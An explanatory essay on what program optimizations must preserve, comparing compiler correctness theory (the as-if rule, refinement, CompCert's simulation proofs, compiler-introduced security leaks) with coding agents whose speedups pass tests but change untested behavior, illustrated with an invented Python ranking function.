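# What optimizing compilers teach about coding agents that speed up code but break unstated behavior

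## How compilers and coding agents make programs faster

Program optimization means rewriting a program so that it runs faster or uses less memory while still doing the same job. Compilers have done this automatically since the 1950s. A compiler is a program that turns source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C, into instructions that a processor can execute. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes translation and optimization as a compiler's two core functions. In the last few years, programmers have also begun to use coding agents for optimization. A coding agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. When asked to speed up software, it rewrites the source code itself.

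The hard part of the definition is deciding what counts as "the same job". Compiler writers work from a written specification of what a rewrite must preserve, while people who hand the work to an agent mostly supply some tests and a sentence or two of instructions.

### Inside a compiler

*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) defines a compiler as a finite set of functions, each either a lowering or a rewrite, and an order in which to apply them. A lowering translates a program into a language closer to the machine. A rewrite produces a new program in the same language. In LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework, a frontend lowers C to an intermediate representation (IR), a language internal to the compiler. A middle stage then rewrites the IR, and a backend lowers the result to assembly, the readable form of machine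 instructions.

Much of the optimization happens in the middle stage, as a sequence of passes. Each pass searches the program for one kind of opportunity and rewrites the code wherever it finds one. Compiler writers call the program before a rewrite the source and the program after it the target, so the target of one pass is the source of the next.

Take this loop in C, which fills an array of whole numbers:

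```c
for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
    out[i] = in[i] * (width * height);
```

If `width` and `height` stay the same for the whole loop, so does their product, and a loop of a million rounds computes it a million times. The pass known as loop-invariant code motion moves the multiplication in front of the loop:

```c
unsigned area = width * height;
for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
    out[i] = in[i] * area;
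```

LLVM does this on the IR, but the effect is the same as in the C version. The program produces the same array of numbers in less time.

Even this harmless rewrite has conditions, which LLVM's developers describe in the comments of *LICM.cpp*, the file that contains the pass. Nothing the computation depends on may change inside the loop, and the computation must be safe to run in its new place. Multiplying two whole numbers is safe anywhere, but dividing them can crash if the divisor is zero. If the loop runs zero times, the source never divides, so a target that divides before the loop could introduce a crash. Reading from memory needs a further check. Suppose the program reads `width` from memory each time round the loop. A write to `out` might overwrite that location, so the pass moves the read only if it can determine that nothing the loop writes overlaps with it.

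Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which are slow to divide. If a loop divides many numbers by the same divisor *d*, it is faster to compute 1/*d* once and multiply by it. But a computer rounds 1/*d* to a limited number of digits, and the rounding error can carry over into the result. In the usual 64-bit format, 49 ÷ 49 is exactly 1, but 49 × (1/49) is 0.9999999999999999. LLVM makes this replacement only where a flag on the division allows it, and programmers give that permission with a compiler option such as `-ffast-math`.

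When the pass cannot establish that its conditions hold, it leaves the code slow. For example, it never moves a write to memory out of a loop in which a coroutine, a function that can pause halfway and resume later, can pause. If it did, the memory holding the coroutine's variables might be gone by the time the write ran. The developers note in the comments that this restriction hurts performance and that they have no general solution.

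In C and C++, the as-if rule determines what the conditions protect. It lets a compiler change anything as long as the program's observable behavior stays as the standard requires. Researchers make this idea precise with a relation called refinement, under which the transformed program may do only what the original was already allowed to do.

But a fixed set of rewrites can miss large improvements. Mikek and colleagues give the example of a C function that finds the total number of 1s in the binary forms of all numbers from 1 to *k*. It uses two nested loops, and its running time grows as *k* log *k*. LLVM's passes do not recognize the inner loop as bit counting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, replaced both loops with a single loop that calculates how often each binary digit is 1 across the whole range. The new version's running time grows as log *k*. When *k* is one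 million, it needs about 20 loop iterations instead of about 19 million. Mikek and colleagues conclude that LLMs can find opportunities that compilers miss but often produce incorrect code, while compilers are conservative and reliable.

### How an agent optimizes

A coding agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, which blend into each other. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says that its agent, Codex, may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for performance work, describes the loop for such tasks as profiling the program (measuring where its time goes), diagnosing the bottleneck, editing without breaking anything, and checking that the gain is real.

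*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives agents step-by-step instructions for speeding up code. Its benchmark has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, including NumPy and pandas, which many scientists use for numerical work and data tables. The agent receives a library's repository, which contains all its files, and a short script that runs slowly. It explores the repository, times the script, edits the library, and times the script again. It then finds the relevant part of the test suite, a set of small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, and checks that no test has begun to fail. If the script is no faster, the agent tries another approach. When it is satisfied, it issues a command to finish.

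The agent must produce a repository that is "functionally equivalent" to the original. The only explanation of this phrase in the instructions is that the changes should introduce no new bugs and should not make passing tests fail. Running every test may take a long time, so the agent also has to work out for itself which ones matter. The tests are extensive, at least in these libraries. In the median task, 7,723 of them run the code that a human expert changed to make the same script faster.

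*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a run from start to finish that shows most clearly how far an agent's edits can go. The system wraps an agent in an outer program that rebuilds the software after each submission, runs the tests that the edit affects, profiles the result and sends the agent back to improve the submission even if it works, up to five times. The task was to speed up a NumPy function that replaces text in arrays of strings, and the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded. The first two submissions added shortcuts in Python. The profiler had shown that most of the time went into creating a separate object for each string in NumPy's C code, which Python's own profiler cannot inspect. So the third submission added a purpose-built routine in C, whereas no compiler has a pass that writes a new routine in another language. The fourth submission refined the routine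 and made the function 5.87 times as fast as the original. The fifth was slightly slower, so the system kept the fourth.

An agent left to itself usually stops much earlier. Deng and colleagues report that it signals completion once the relevant tests pass and it sees a noticeable speedup. Ma and colleagues also found that agents whose code ended up slower than the human expert's typically quit after 30 to 50 of the 100 actions they were allowed. They tested models up to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and newer ones may well persist for longer. Persistence affects how much speed the agent finds, but the model still decides when the work is finished. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent runs the tests and then hands back something it "believes works".

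LLVM makes a rewrite only when it can establish that the rewrite is safe, whereas an agent's change goes in even when no test covers it. The agent can reason about the untested cases and read documentation that no compiler would understand, but nothing in the loop requires it to. This is why Zhang and colleagues hold that any workflow in which an LLM modifies code directly needs a separate validation step, which a deterministic compiler does not need. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 agent-written performance fixes that projects had accepted and found that 14 changed the program's behavior on untested inputs.

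### Behavior that nobody wrote down

Whether such a change matters depends on who relied on the old behavior. A program's semantics is what it does when it runs, as fixed by a definition of its language, and that always includes more than its author had in mind. The author writes down some of this behavior in a specification, comment or test, and some of it matters to nobody. The program's unstated semantics is the remaining behavior, which callers or users rely on but no specification, test or comment records.

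Any popular piece of software probably has a lot of unstated behavior that other programs depend on. *Software Engineering at Google* calls this tendency Hyrum's law, after Google engineer Hyrum Wright. According to the law, once an interface (the set of functions through which other programs use a piece of software) has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behavior of it, whatever its documentation promises.

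Their example is a Python set, a collection with no promised order. If you put five words into a set and print them, they appear in an arbitrary order, such as durian, carrot, apple, eggplant, banana. Most programmers know not to rely on that order, but a library may copy the elements into a reply that it sends to another program. That program's author, who never sees the set, may come to rely on their order. Some languages deliberately shuffle the order to discourage this. The Google engineers have found code that uses the shuffling as a source of random numbers and would break if the shuffling stopped.

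The law directly hinders optimization. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, from the team behind Google's C++ libraries, describes a hash function, which turns a piece of data into a number so that a program can find it again quickly. Other code had come to rely on how this function behaved. Some tests relied on a table's elements always coming out in the same order, and some production systems used the hash values as permanent labels for stored data. This dependence held up attempts to make the function faster and better.

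An optimizer has to treat some observable behavior as free to change. Running time is observable too, and somebody may depend on a program being slow, so Hyrum's law, read literally, would forbid all optimization. The Google engineers instead compare the law to entropy, as something to plan for and reduce but not eliminate. This leaves open who decides which behavior an optimizer may change, and on what basis.

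### A function to speed up

A small invented example makes the question concrete. An online shop has this Python function:

```python
def top_customers(orders):
    """Return customers ranked by total spending."""
    totals = {}
    for order in orders:
        name = order["customer"]
        totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0.0) + order["amount"]
    return sorted(totals.items(), key=lambda t: t[1], reverse=True)
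```

It goes through the orders in the sequence they arrived and adds each amount, a floating-point number, to that customer's total. Then it sorts the customers by total, largest first. Python's sort keeps equal items in their existing order, and the table of totals keeps customers in the order of their first purchase, so when two customers have equal totals, the one who bought first comes first. If an order has no amount, `order["amount"]` raises an error and the caller gets no ranking. The one-line description at the top doesn't cover any of this behavior.

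The shop asks an agent to make the function faster. The agent rewrites it to split the orders among several parallel processes. Each process copies its amounts into a NumPy array and adds them up per customer, and a last step merges the partial totals, sorts them from smallest to largest and reverses the list. The new version is 8 times faster (both the shop and this figure are invented) and passes every test in the suite. In those tests, all amounts are whole dollars, no two customers have equal totals, and every order has an amount.

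On other inputs the source and the target differ:

| Input | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's orders are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the split falls after the first | Ana's total is 0.6000000000000001 | Ana's total is 0.6 |
| Ana and Ben both total 50.00, and Ana bought first | Ana, then Ben | Ben, then Ana |
| One of Ben's orders has no amount | An error and no ranking | A ranking with Ben at the top and a total of NaN |

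The first difference comes from rounding. A computer rounds after every floating-point addition, so the grouping of the additions can change the last digit. The source adds 0.10 and 0.20 first, while the target adds 0.20 and 0.30 first. Whole-dollar amounts of ordinary size need no rounding, so the tests cannot detect the change. The second difference comes from the reversal at the end, which also reverses the order of tied customers.

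The third starts with the array, which must have a value in every position. The agent's code fills the gap with NaN ("not a number"), a special floating-point value for results that do not exist. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. NumPy sorts NaN after all numbers, so the reversal puts it first.

The differences can also combine. If Ben has a single order of 0.60, the source ranks Ana above him because of the stray last digit in her total. In the target their totals are equal, and because it breaks ties in the opposite order, it ranks Ben above Ana.

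A marketing team that writes to its hundred best customers might never notice the first two changes, and might even prefer 0.6. An accountant who compares this month's file with last month's line by line would notice both immediately. A nightly billing job that relied on the error to stop it whenever an order arrived damaged would now run to the end. The repository does not record which of these callers exist.

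## Which behavior an optimization must preserve

Nobody at the shop wrote down which effects of `top_customers` the agent had to keep. The C standard specifies this for C programs in a list of three items, and researchers who prove compilers correct have defined it mathematically.

### The C standard's list

The C standard comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. In a committee draft of its 2011 edition, ISO (2011) defines what a C program means by describing an abstract machine, an imaginary computer that carries out every operation as written and on which speed does not matter. A real compiler need not imitate this machine step by step. It has to match it in three respects:

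- The program reads and writes volatile objects exactly as the abstract machine would. Programmers put the keyword `volatile` on variables that something outside the program may read or change, such as the control register of a device.
- When the program ends, its files hold the same data that the abstract machine would have written.
- Input and output on interactive devices, such as a terminal, happen in the required order, so that a prompt appears before the program waits for an answer.

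ISO calls this the program's observable behavior. Under the as-if rule, everything else is free to change.

The list leaves out most of what happens inside a running program, including the values of ordinary variables and the number of multiplications. LLVM may therefore compute `width * height` once instead of a million times. The list also leaves out running time and secrets that remain in memory, although some users care a great deal about both.

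The rule can allow an optimization on one machine and forbid it on another. One of ISO's examples is the sum `a + 32760 + b + 5` on a computer whose whole numbers run from −32768 to 32767. A compiler could save an addition by combining the constants in advance and computing `(a + b) + 32765`. If `a` is −32754 and `b` is −15, the source, evaluated from left to right, gives 6, then −9, then −4. The target first computes `a + b`, which is −32769 and out of range. If the machine halts a program on overflow, the rewrite introduces a crash, so the compiler may not make it. If the machine instead silently wraps the result around to the other end of the range, the target also gives −4, and the rewrite is legal.

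Rounding can change the result of rearranged floating-point arithmetic even when nothing overflows, so a compiler generally cannot simplify `(x - y) + y` to `x`. If the shop's function were in C and the program wrote Ana's total to a file, the agent's regrouping of the additions would violate the C standard.

### Programs as sets of behaviors

The standard describes its abstract machine in English, which is not precise enough for a proof. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) uses traces instead. It describes part of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source prescribes.

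A trace is the sequence of events in one run, and an event is a call from the program to the world outside it. Each event records the function's name, the arguments the program passed and the value it received. For example, if a program reads a number and prints its double, and the user types 3, the trace is `read() → 3` followed by `print(6)`.

A behavior is a trace together with whether and how the run ends. CompCert's *Whole-program behaviors*, the file of formal definitions, lists four cases. The program may terminate with an exit code. It may run forever without producing further events, or it may keep producing events forever, as a server does. Or it may "go wrong", which means only that it reaches undefined behavior, such as reading past the end of an array. A program that detects a missing amount, prints an error message and exits has terminated normally.

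Write B(P) for the set of all behaviors that program P can have. For the doubling program, it contains one behavior for every number the user might type. A target T refines a source S when

B(T) ⊆ B(S)

This means the target can do only what the source could have done. If S can reach undefined behavior after some trace, the language places no requirement on what follows, so B(S) must also include every behavior that begins with that trace. Knothe and Bringmann (2026) conclude that a compiler may replace undefined behavior with anything but must keep the trace up to that point. If a source program prints "start" and then divides by zero, the target must still print "start". Leroy's 2009 theorem was weaker and gave no guarantee about such a program.

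The C standard allows some optimizations that change a program's trace. For example, many C compilers replace a call to `printf` that prints a fixed line of text with a call to the simpler function `puts`. The output is the same, so the replacement respects the standard's list. But under Leroy's definition, an event includes the function's name, so the trace changes.

Both definitions cover only the externally visible behavior of a whole program. If the shop's program printed only the names of its ten best customers, the stray digit in Ana's total would usually not affect any event. A compiler pass that works on one function at a time cannot rely on this. It has to allow for any caller, so it preserves the function's return value on every input.

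### Why refinement has a direction

Nearly every C compiler would be incorrect if source and target had to have exactly the same set of behaviors. Suppose the function `f` prints "f", the function `g` prints "g", and a C program calls `max(f(), g())`. C does not specify the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so the source has two behaviors, one that prints "fg" and one that prints "gf". A compiled program normally runs its instructions in one fixed order, so it has only one of the two.

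CompCert's *A deterministic evaluation strategy for C* describes the evaluation order CompCert chose. The compiled program first evaluates the parts of an expression that have side effects, starting with the leftmost and innermost, and then the rest. In the example, it prints "fg". For `x + f()`, where `f` changes `x` from 1 to 10 and returns 0, it gets 10. A compiler whose compiled program reads `x` first and gets 1 is just as correct.

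*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which describes a tool for checking LLVM's rewrites, gives the general rule that a transformation may remove nondeterminism but not add it. For example, if a language guarantees that a program prints "fg", a compiled version that sometimes prints "gf" has a behavior the source never had.

Undefined behavior is also a reason to prefer refinement to equality. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give an example in LLVM IR. With the names changed, its source is this function:

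```llvm
define i16 @source(i16 %a, i16 %b) {
  %q = sdiv i16 %a, %b
  ret i16 %q
}
```

The source function divides one 16-bit integer by another and returns the quotient. LLVM places no requirement on a program that divides by zero. The target returns 8888 if `%b` is zero and otherwise divides as before. The number 8888 is arbitrary, but the source could have returned it, so the target refines the source. If the two functions are swapped, the refinement check fails because the new source always returns 8888 when `%b` is zero, and the plain division does not preserve that result.

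For the same reason, a compiler may delete a division whose result the program never uses, even if the divisor might be zero, because this only removes a possible failure. Moving a division in front of a loop that may run zero times can add a failure that the source program didn't have, so LLVM's pass has to check for this.

A program usually becomes more defined at each stage of compilation. Lopes and Regehr illustrate this with the addition of two `int` values in C. The C standard guarantees a correct result only between −32767 and 32767. In LLVM IR, the range typically grows to about ±2 billion, and results outside it are still undefined. On an ordinary processor, those results wrap around. Each stage refines the one before by allowing only a subset of its behaviors, so the machine code also refines the C program. Compiler writers can therefore prove a compiler correct one pass at a time.

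If a source program has no undefined or unspecified behavior, refinement requires the optimized program to behave the same way. The shop's function has no such behavior, at least on the inputs in the table, because Python fixes the order of the additions, the order of tied customers and the error for a missing amount. All three rows therefore fail refinement, including the 0.6, even though the marketing team might prefer it.

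Leroy also considers the looser requirement of preserving only a specification of the application. Suppose the specification is "print a prime number". If the source prints 7 and the target prints 11, both satisfy the specification, but the target does not refine the source. The one-line description of `top_customers` could serve as such a specification, and it would let the agent reverse the order of tied customers. This requirement allows more optimizations, but somebody first has to write the specification, and whoever changes it later may have to redo the proof.

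Refinement does not require a written specification of the application. If the source never goes wrong, refinement preserves every requirement that all of the source's behaviors meet, including those nobody thought of. This makes it attractive for protecting unstated semantics, as long as the relevant behavior appears in the trace.

### CompCert's theorem and how to prove it

Under CompCert's main theorem, if CompCert compiles S to T, and S never goes wrong, then T refines S, meaning B(T) ⊆ B(S). Somebody has to establish separately that S never goes wrong, for example by proving that it never reads outside an array. CompCert's definitions also support a version of the theorem that applies to individual runs. If a program reaches undefined behavior only when the user types 7, the guarantee still covers a run in which the user types 3.

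The proof works by simulation. It treats a running program as a series of states, each consisting of the contents of memory and the place the program has reached. Take this source, in which nothing ever uses `y`:

```c
x = read();
y = x * 2;
print(x + 1);
```

The target omits the second line. To compare the two, the prover defines which states match. Here, a source state matches a target state if `x` has the same value in both and both programs have the same calls to `read` and `print` still ahead of them. If the user types 5, the two runs line up as follows:

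| Source step | Event | Target's steps |
|---|---|---|
| `x = read()` | `read() → 5` | The same step |
| `y = x * 2` | None | None |
| `print(x + 1)` | `print(6)` | The same step |

A forward simulation has to establish three facts:

1. The two programs start in matching states.
2. Whenever the source takes a step from a matching state, the target can take zero or more steps that produce the same event and lead to a matching state again.
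3. If the source has finished, a matching target has finished too, with the same exit code.

Joining the steps together then shows that the target can reproduce any complete run of the source.

Because the target may take "zero or more" steps for each source step, a stuck target could match a source that loops forever without producing events. Leroy prevents this by attaching a measure to each source state, which must shrink whenever the target takes no step. In the example, the measure could be the number of deleted lines before the next line that the target keeps. This number is 1 before the second line and 0 after it. The measure cannot shrink forever, so the target must eventually take a step.

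Some proofs cover only programs that terminate. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write a correctness proof for one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for the language of the Rocq proof assistant. The agent took about 96 hours, using as a template the proof of a closely related pass, which had taken human experts several months. The agent also proved, with a counterexample, that the template's method for programs that run forever does not carry over to this pass. The finished theorem applies only when the source program terminates, so a theorem of this form gives no assurance about a server, which is meant to run indefinitely.

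Forward simulation has a more basic weakness. It shows that the target can do whatever the source does, B(S) ⊆ B(T), but an optimization must guarantee the reverse, B(T) ⊆ B(S). A target that randomly either behaves like the source or deletes a file would pass.

Backward simulation starts from the target. For every step the target takes from a matching state, the source must be able to take zero or more steps that produce the same event and restore the match. The target must also never get stuck where the source could continue. This proves refinement directly, but it is usually harder than forward simulation. A compiler may turn a line such as `x = a + b * c` into several machine instructions. After the first instruction, the target is halfway through the line, and no source state naturally corresponds to it. A forward proof can skip these halfway states because it starts with a complete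 source step and only has to show that the states match after the last instruction.

CompCert's developers mostly prove the easier direction and then use determinism to obtain the harder one. Leaving input aside for a moment, the argument is short:

1. The source has at least one behavior, and by assumption it does not go wrong.
2. By forward simulation, the target has this behavior too.
3. The target is deterministic, so it has no other behavior.
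4. Everything the target does is therefore something the source could do.

The coin-tossing target fails at the third step.

A program that reads a number has many behaviors even if it is otherwise deterministic, which complicates the argument. Knothe and Bringmann prove that the argument still works if the target is determinate and the source is receptive. A program is determinate if two of its runs can differ only after the outside world has given different answers. It is receptive if, whenever it can continue after one answer to a call, it can continue after any other. Suppose the target calls `read` and receives 7, but the only known source run received 5. By forward simulation, the target also has a run that receives 5. Because the target is determinate, both of its runs make the same call here and differ only in the answer. Because the source is receptive, it could also have received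 7. Repeating the argument for each event covers the whole trace.

Forward simulation does not hold for the step that fixes C's evaluation order, because the source can print "gf" and the target cannot. CompCert's developers use backward simulation to prove that step correct and forward simulation for later passes. Multithreaded programs, which CompCert does not support, are a bigger obstacle because the threads' steps can interleave in many ways, making even the target nondeterministic.

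The need to prove optimizations correct also limits which ones a verified compiler includes. According to Knothe and Bringmann, the official version of CompCert has no loop transformations, so it does not even move a repeated multiplication out of a loop. Step-by-step matching suits local changes but is awkward when a rewrite alters the structure of the code. Knothe and Bringmann instead describe what a whole statement does from start to finish. They used this method to verify several loop optimizations, including full unrolling, which replaces a loop with one copy of its body for each iteration.

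### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

Users of a verified compiler might hope for three different things:

- **Refinement:** If the compiler produces a target, the target refines the source.
- **Listed outcomes:** Every attempt ends either in a target or in an error report, and in nothing else.
- **Totality:** The compiler does produce a target for the programs its users want to compile.

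A compiler that rejects every program with an error report still meets Leroy's definition of a verified compiler. The definition requires only that any target the compiler produces refines its source, and that every attempt ends in one of the two listed outcomes. This compiler never produces a target, so it never violates the first requirement, and an error report is one of the listed outcomes. The article accepts that such a compiler is "verified, although useless". For Leroy, whether a compiler succeeds on the programs people care about is a question of quality, which testing should answer.

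If an optimizer's source and target are in the same language, it can meet all three guarantees with almost no work by returning the source unchanged. LLVM does this on a small scale whenever a pass cannot establish that its conditions hold. The code then gets no faster, because none of the guarantees concerns speed.

### The time, a full memory and a shuffled set

The definition gives clear answers for a program that reads a number, but some ordinary programs are harder to judge.

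A program that prints the current time gives different output on every run, so the source and target would seem to disagree if we compared only their output. Comparing traces avoids this problem because the event for reading the clock includes the time the operating system returned. B(S) contains one behavior for each possible time. A faster target may read the clock two seconds earlier and print an earlier time, but the source would have printed the same time if it had received that value. A target that always prints 12:00 does not refine the source, because it prints 12:00 even when the operating system returned 12:05.

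The result is stranger for a program that times a long computation by reading the clock before and after it and printing the difference. The computation produces no events, so the target may read the clock twice in a row, do the computation afterward, and report that the work took almost no time. Every trace the target produces is one that the source could have produced on a very fast processor. The target must still read the clock twice, because dropping a read would remove an event.

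The usual definitions of preserved behavior treat memory as unlimited. In Leroy's model, a request for memory always succeeds in both the source and target programs, so CompCert's theorem does not cover a real computer running out of memory. ISO's *Information technology — Programming languages — C* (2024), the current C standard, likewise excludes programs and data too large for a particular system. If an agent makes a program faster by storing intermediate results, and memory use rises from 6 to 20 gigabytes, the target program can satisfy the definition and still crash on a computer with 16 gigabytes.

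*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, treating a security exploit as a behavior that an attacker can obtain from the compiled program but not from its source. In one example, the source language has unlimited memory and the target language does not. No source behavior corresponds to the target's out-of-memory error, so an attacker who triggers it has found an exploit. By this standard, even a compiler that never changes how much memory a program needs would be at fault on any real machine. One could instead count each request for memory as an event that the operating system may refuse, but then a compiler could no longer remove an unnecessary request, because the removal would change the trace.

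Whether an optimization is correct can depend on what counts as the source. Suppose a program prints a set of five words. If the language leaves their order open, B(S) contains all 120 possible orders, and the target may print any of them. If the source is a particular implementation whose hash function always produces one order, B(S) contains only that order, and a target whose new hash function changes it is incorrect.

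Tests that expect the old order in effect apply the second definition, even if the documentation gives the first. Engineers who wanted to improve Abseil's hash function ran into this conflict. Even the first definition permits some changes that break existing code. A target that prints the words in the same order every time refines a source that shuffles them, because the source could have produced each of those runs. But Google's engineers found code that used the shuffling to get random numbers, and this target would break it. That code needs the order to vary from run to run, while refinement only requires that each run, taken by itself, was possible before.

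## Behavior that matters to users but that language standards do not protect

A compiler can follow the C standard exactly and still remove a protection that a programmer deliberately wrote. D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) named this problem in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*. A correctness-security gap arises when an optimization is sound and correctly implemented, yet the compiled program loses a security guarantee that the source code had. The researchers do not call such compilers buggy, because nobody designed them to preserve these guarantees. Some of the paper's examples depend on undefined behavior, but others involve programs with no mistakes.

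### A password left in memory

Programs often overwrite a password after using it, so that an attacker who later manages to read the program's memory will not find it there. In C, this might look as follows:

```c
void log_in(void) {
    char password[64];
    read_password(password);
    check_password(password);
    memset(password, 0, sizeof password);
}
```

The call to `memset` fills the array with zeros. An optimizing compiler can delete it in three steps:

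1. The array is a local variable, so the program can no longer use it once the function returns.
2. Nothing reads the array between the call to `memset` and the return.
3. A write that nothing reads is a dead store. Removing it cannot change any later result, so the pass known as dead store elimination removes it.

The target has the same input and output as the source, and refinement holds. But the computer does not clear memory when a function returns, so the password stays in memory until other data overwrites it, and a flaw elsewhere in the program may expose it. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) cites a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, that its developers patched in 2016. A malicious server could read a user's private keys by combining failed erasures with a separate memory leak.

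Ordinary tests cannot detect a missing erasure, because the function still does everything else correctly. According to Yang and colleagues, the only reliable check is to inspect the generated machine code by hand.

Correctness proofs miss the problem because of what they count as an observation. D’Silva and colleagues make this choice explicit with a function obs, which maps an execution to the part of it that a particular observer can see. A target is then acceptable if

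for every execution *t* of the target, there is an execution *s* of the source with obs(*t*) = obs(*s*).

This is refinement with an adjustable observer. (Their full definition also requires the reverse.) They present it as a game in which a security analyst picks an execution of the target and the compiler writer has to answer with a source execution that looks the same. One of their examples is this function:

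```c
int inc(int a) {
    int x = a + 1;
    return a + 1;
}
```

Suppose a compiler removes a variable `x` that nothing uses. An analyst who sees only arguments and return values can't tell the original from the compiled version, because `inc(4)` returns 5 in both. If the analyst can also read what the function leaves in memory, the difference is visible, because only the original leaves a 5 where `x` was stored. The method of proof is the same in both cases.

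However, checking for leaks can be much harder than checking for correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that the correctness of a dead-store removal can be checked in polynomial time, but that deciding whether the removal introduced a new leak is undecidable in general. Even for programs with finitely many states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. They instead propose an approximate algorithm that never adds a leak but sometimes keeps a store it could have removed.

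### Running time that depends on a secret

The C standard also does not specify running time, which is a problem for cryptographic code. Suppose a program compares a guess with a stored password of eight lowercase letters and stops at the first letter that differs. A guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the difference can work out the letters one at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

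Programmers defend against this with constant-time code, in which no branch and no memory address depends on secret data. Meusel (2026), in *How Optimisations undermine Cryptographic Software*, gives an example that looks like this in simplified form:

```cpp
bool match = true;
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
    match = match && (a[i] == b[i]);
```

As written, the loop runs to the end even after a mismatch. But once `match` is false it stays false, so the remaining rounds cannot affect the result. GCC, which like LLVM is a widely used open-source compiler, produces a loop that stops at the first mismatch, as if the programmer had added `if (!match) break;`. The result is still correct for every input, but anyone who times the loop can now tell where the first mismatch is.

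Experienced cryptographers avoid branches. To pick `x` if a secret bit is 1 and `y` if it is 0, they turn the bit into a mask of 32 ones or 32 zeros, then compute `(x & mask) | (y & ~mask)`. One side of the OR is always zero, and the other is the number they want. If compiled as written, this code would execute the same instructions for either value of the bit. But compilers can recognize certain arithmetic patterns of this kind and turn them back into branches.

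In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how well such code survives compilation. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM for six processor architectures. Then they ran each algorithm in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the branches taken and the memory addresses used. They kept all other randomness fixed, so any difference had to come from the key.

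In 44,604 such experiments, Schneider and colleagues found leaks introduced by the compiler on every architecture and at every optimization level, though the mainstream architectures had fewer. Some leaks were in code whose source had been formally proven free of them. The researchers did not assess how many of the leaks an attacker could exploit, and some may reveal nothing useful.

A test that finds no problems applies only to the compilers and processors tested. *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (2025) reports evidence that two libraries, BearSSL and libsodium, keep their constant-time guarantees after compilation. But both are among the libraries whose developers Schneider and colleagues had to notify of problems.

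Ruling out these leaks requires comparing pairs of runs. If two runs have the same public input but different keys, the attacker must see the same thing in both. Recording time in the trace would not be enough, because the standard lets the source take any amount of time with any key. If a target takes 3 microseconds with one key and 5 with another, the source could have taken the same time in each run, but the difference still leaks information about the key.

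### Safety checks with nothing left to find

Optimization can also defeat the tools that programmers use to find memory errors. A sanitizer is a compiler option that adds checks to a program, so that a test run stops with a report when the program does something undefined. AddressSanitizer, for example, surrounds variables with forbidden zones and reports any access to them. Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Look UB*, show how an error can escape it:

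```c
struct Foo { int i; };

struct Foo f;
int size = 5;
memset(&f, 0, size);
```

The variable `f` occupies four bytes, so the fifth zero lands in the forbidden zone. Without optimization, AddressSanitizer reports this. With optimization, Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, proceeds as follows:

1. The optimizer determines that `f` has only four bytes and shortens the write to four. The standard allows this because writing past the end of a variable is undefined.
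2. AddressSanitizer adds its checks to the optimized code, which no longer writes past the end.
3. The test run finishes without a report.

In a sense the target is better than the source, because the overflow is gone. But the mistake is still in the source code, even though the developers' clean test run suggests otherwise. A different compiler, a lower optimization level or one added line for debugging can bring the overflow back in the version that users receive.

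Isemann and colleagues propose a further requirement for compilers, called failure preservation. If a program triggers a sanitizer report without optimization, it must also trigger one with optimization. They generated random faulty programs, compiled each with and without optimization, and found 17 optimizations in Clang and 5 in GCC that break this rule. They then searched existing software for errors that such optimizations had hidden, and found 19 new ones. One, in the video library libmpeg2, had been there since the first recorded version seven years earlier.

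### Two collections of real cases

In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected cases in which a compiler introduced a security bug while following the language standard. They began with about 10,800 reports from the public bug trackers of GCC and LLVM and nearly a million changes to the Linux kernel. Filtering by keyword and report label left 4,827 candidates, from which they confirmed 122 bugs of 48 types after about 1,500 hours of manual work. Compiler developers usually mark reports of such bugs "invalid" because their trackers exist for violations of the standard.

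In 95 of the 122 cases, the compiler relied on an assumption that the program violated, most often that undefined behavior never occurs. The next section explains how such an assumption can lead a compiler to delete a safety check. The other 27 cases involved properties that the language standard does not cover, such as how long a secret stays in memory or how long a computation takes.

These 27 included 25 of the 54 bugs from the Linux kernel but only 2 of the 68 from the compilers' own trackers. Xu and colleagues suspect that programmers know the standard does not protect such properties and so don't bother to report the loss. If so, a compiler's bug tracker is a poor measure of how often this kind of harm occurs.

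Whether the compiler was following the standard is not always clear. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a program calls an error function if a divisor is zero and divides afterward. The error function never returns, but GCC assumed that it would and moved the division before the check, so the program crashed. They treat this as a default assumption that the programmer failed to anticipate. Under refinement it is an ordinary compiler bug, because the source never divides by zero.

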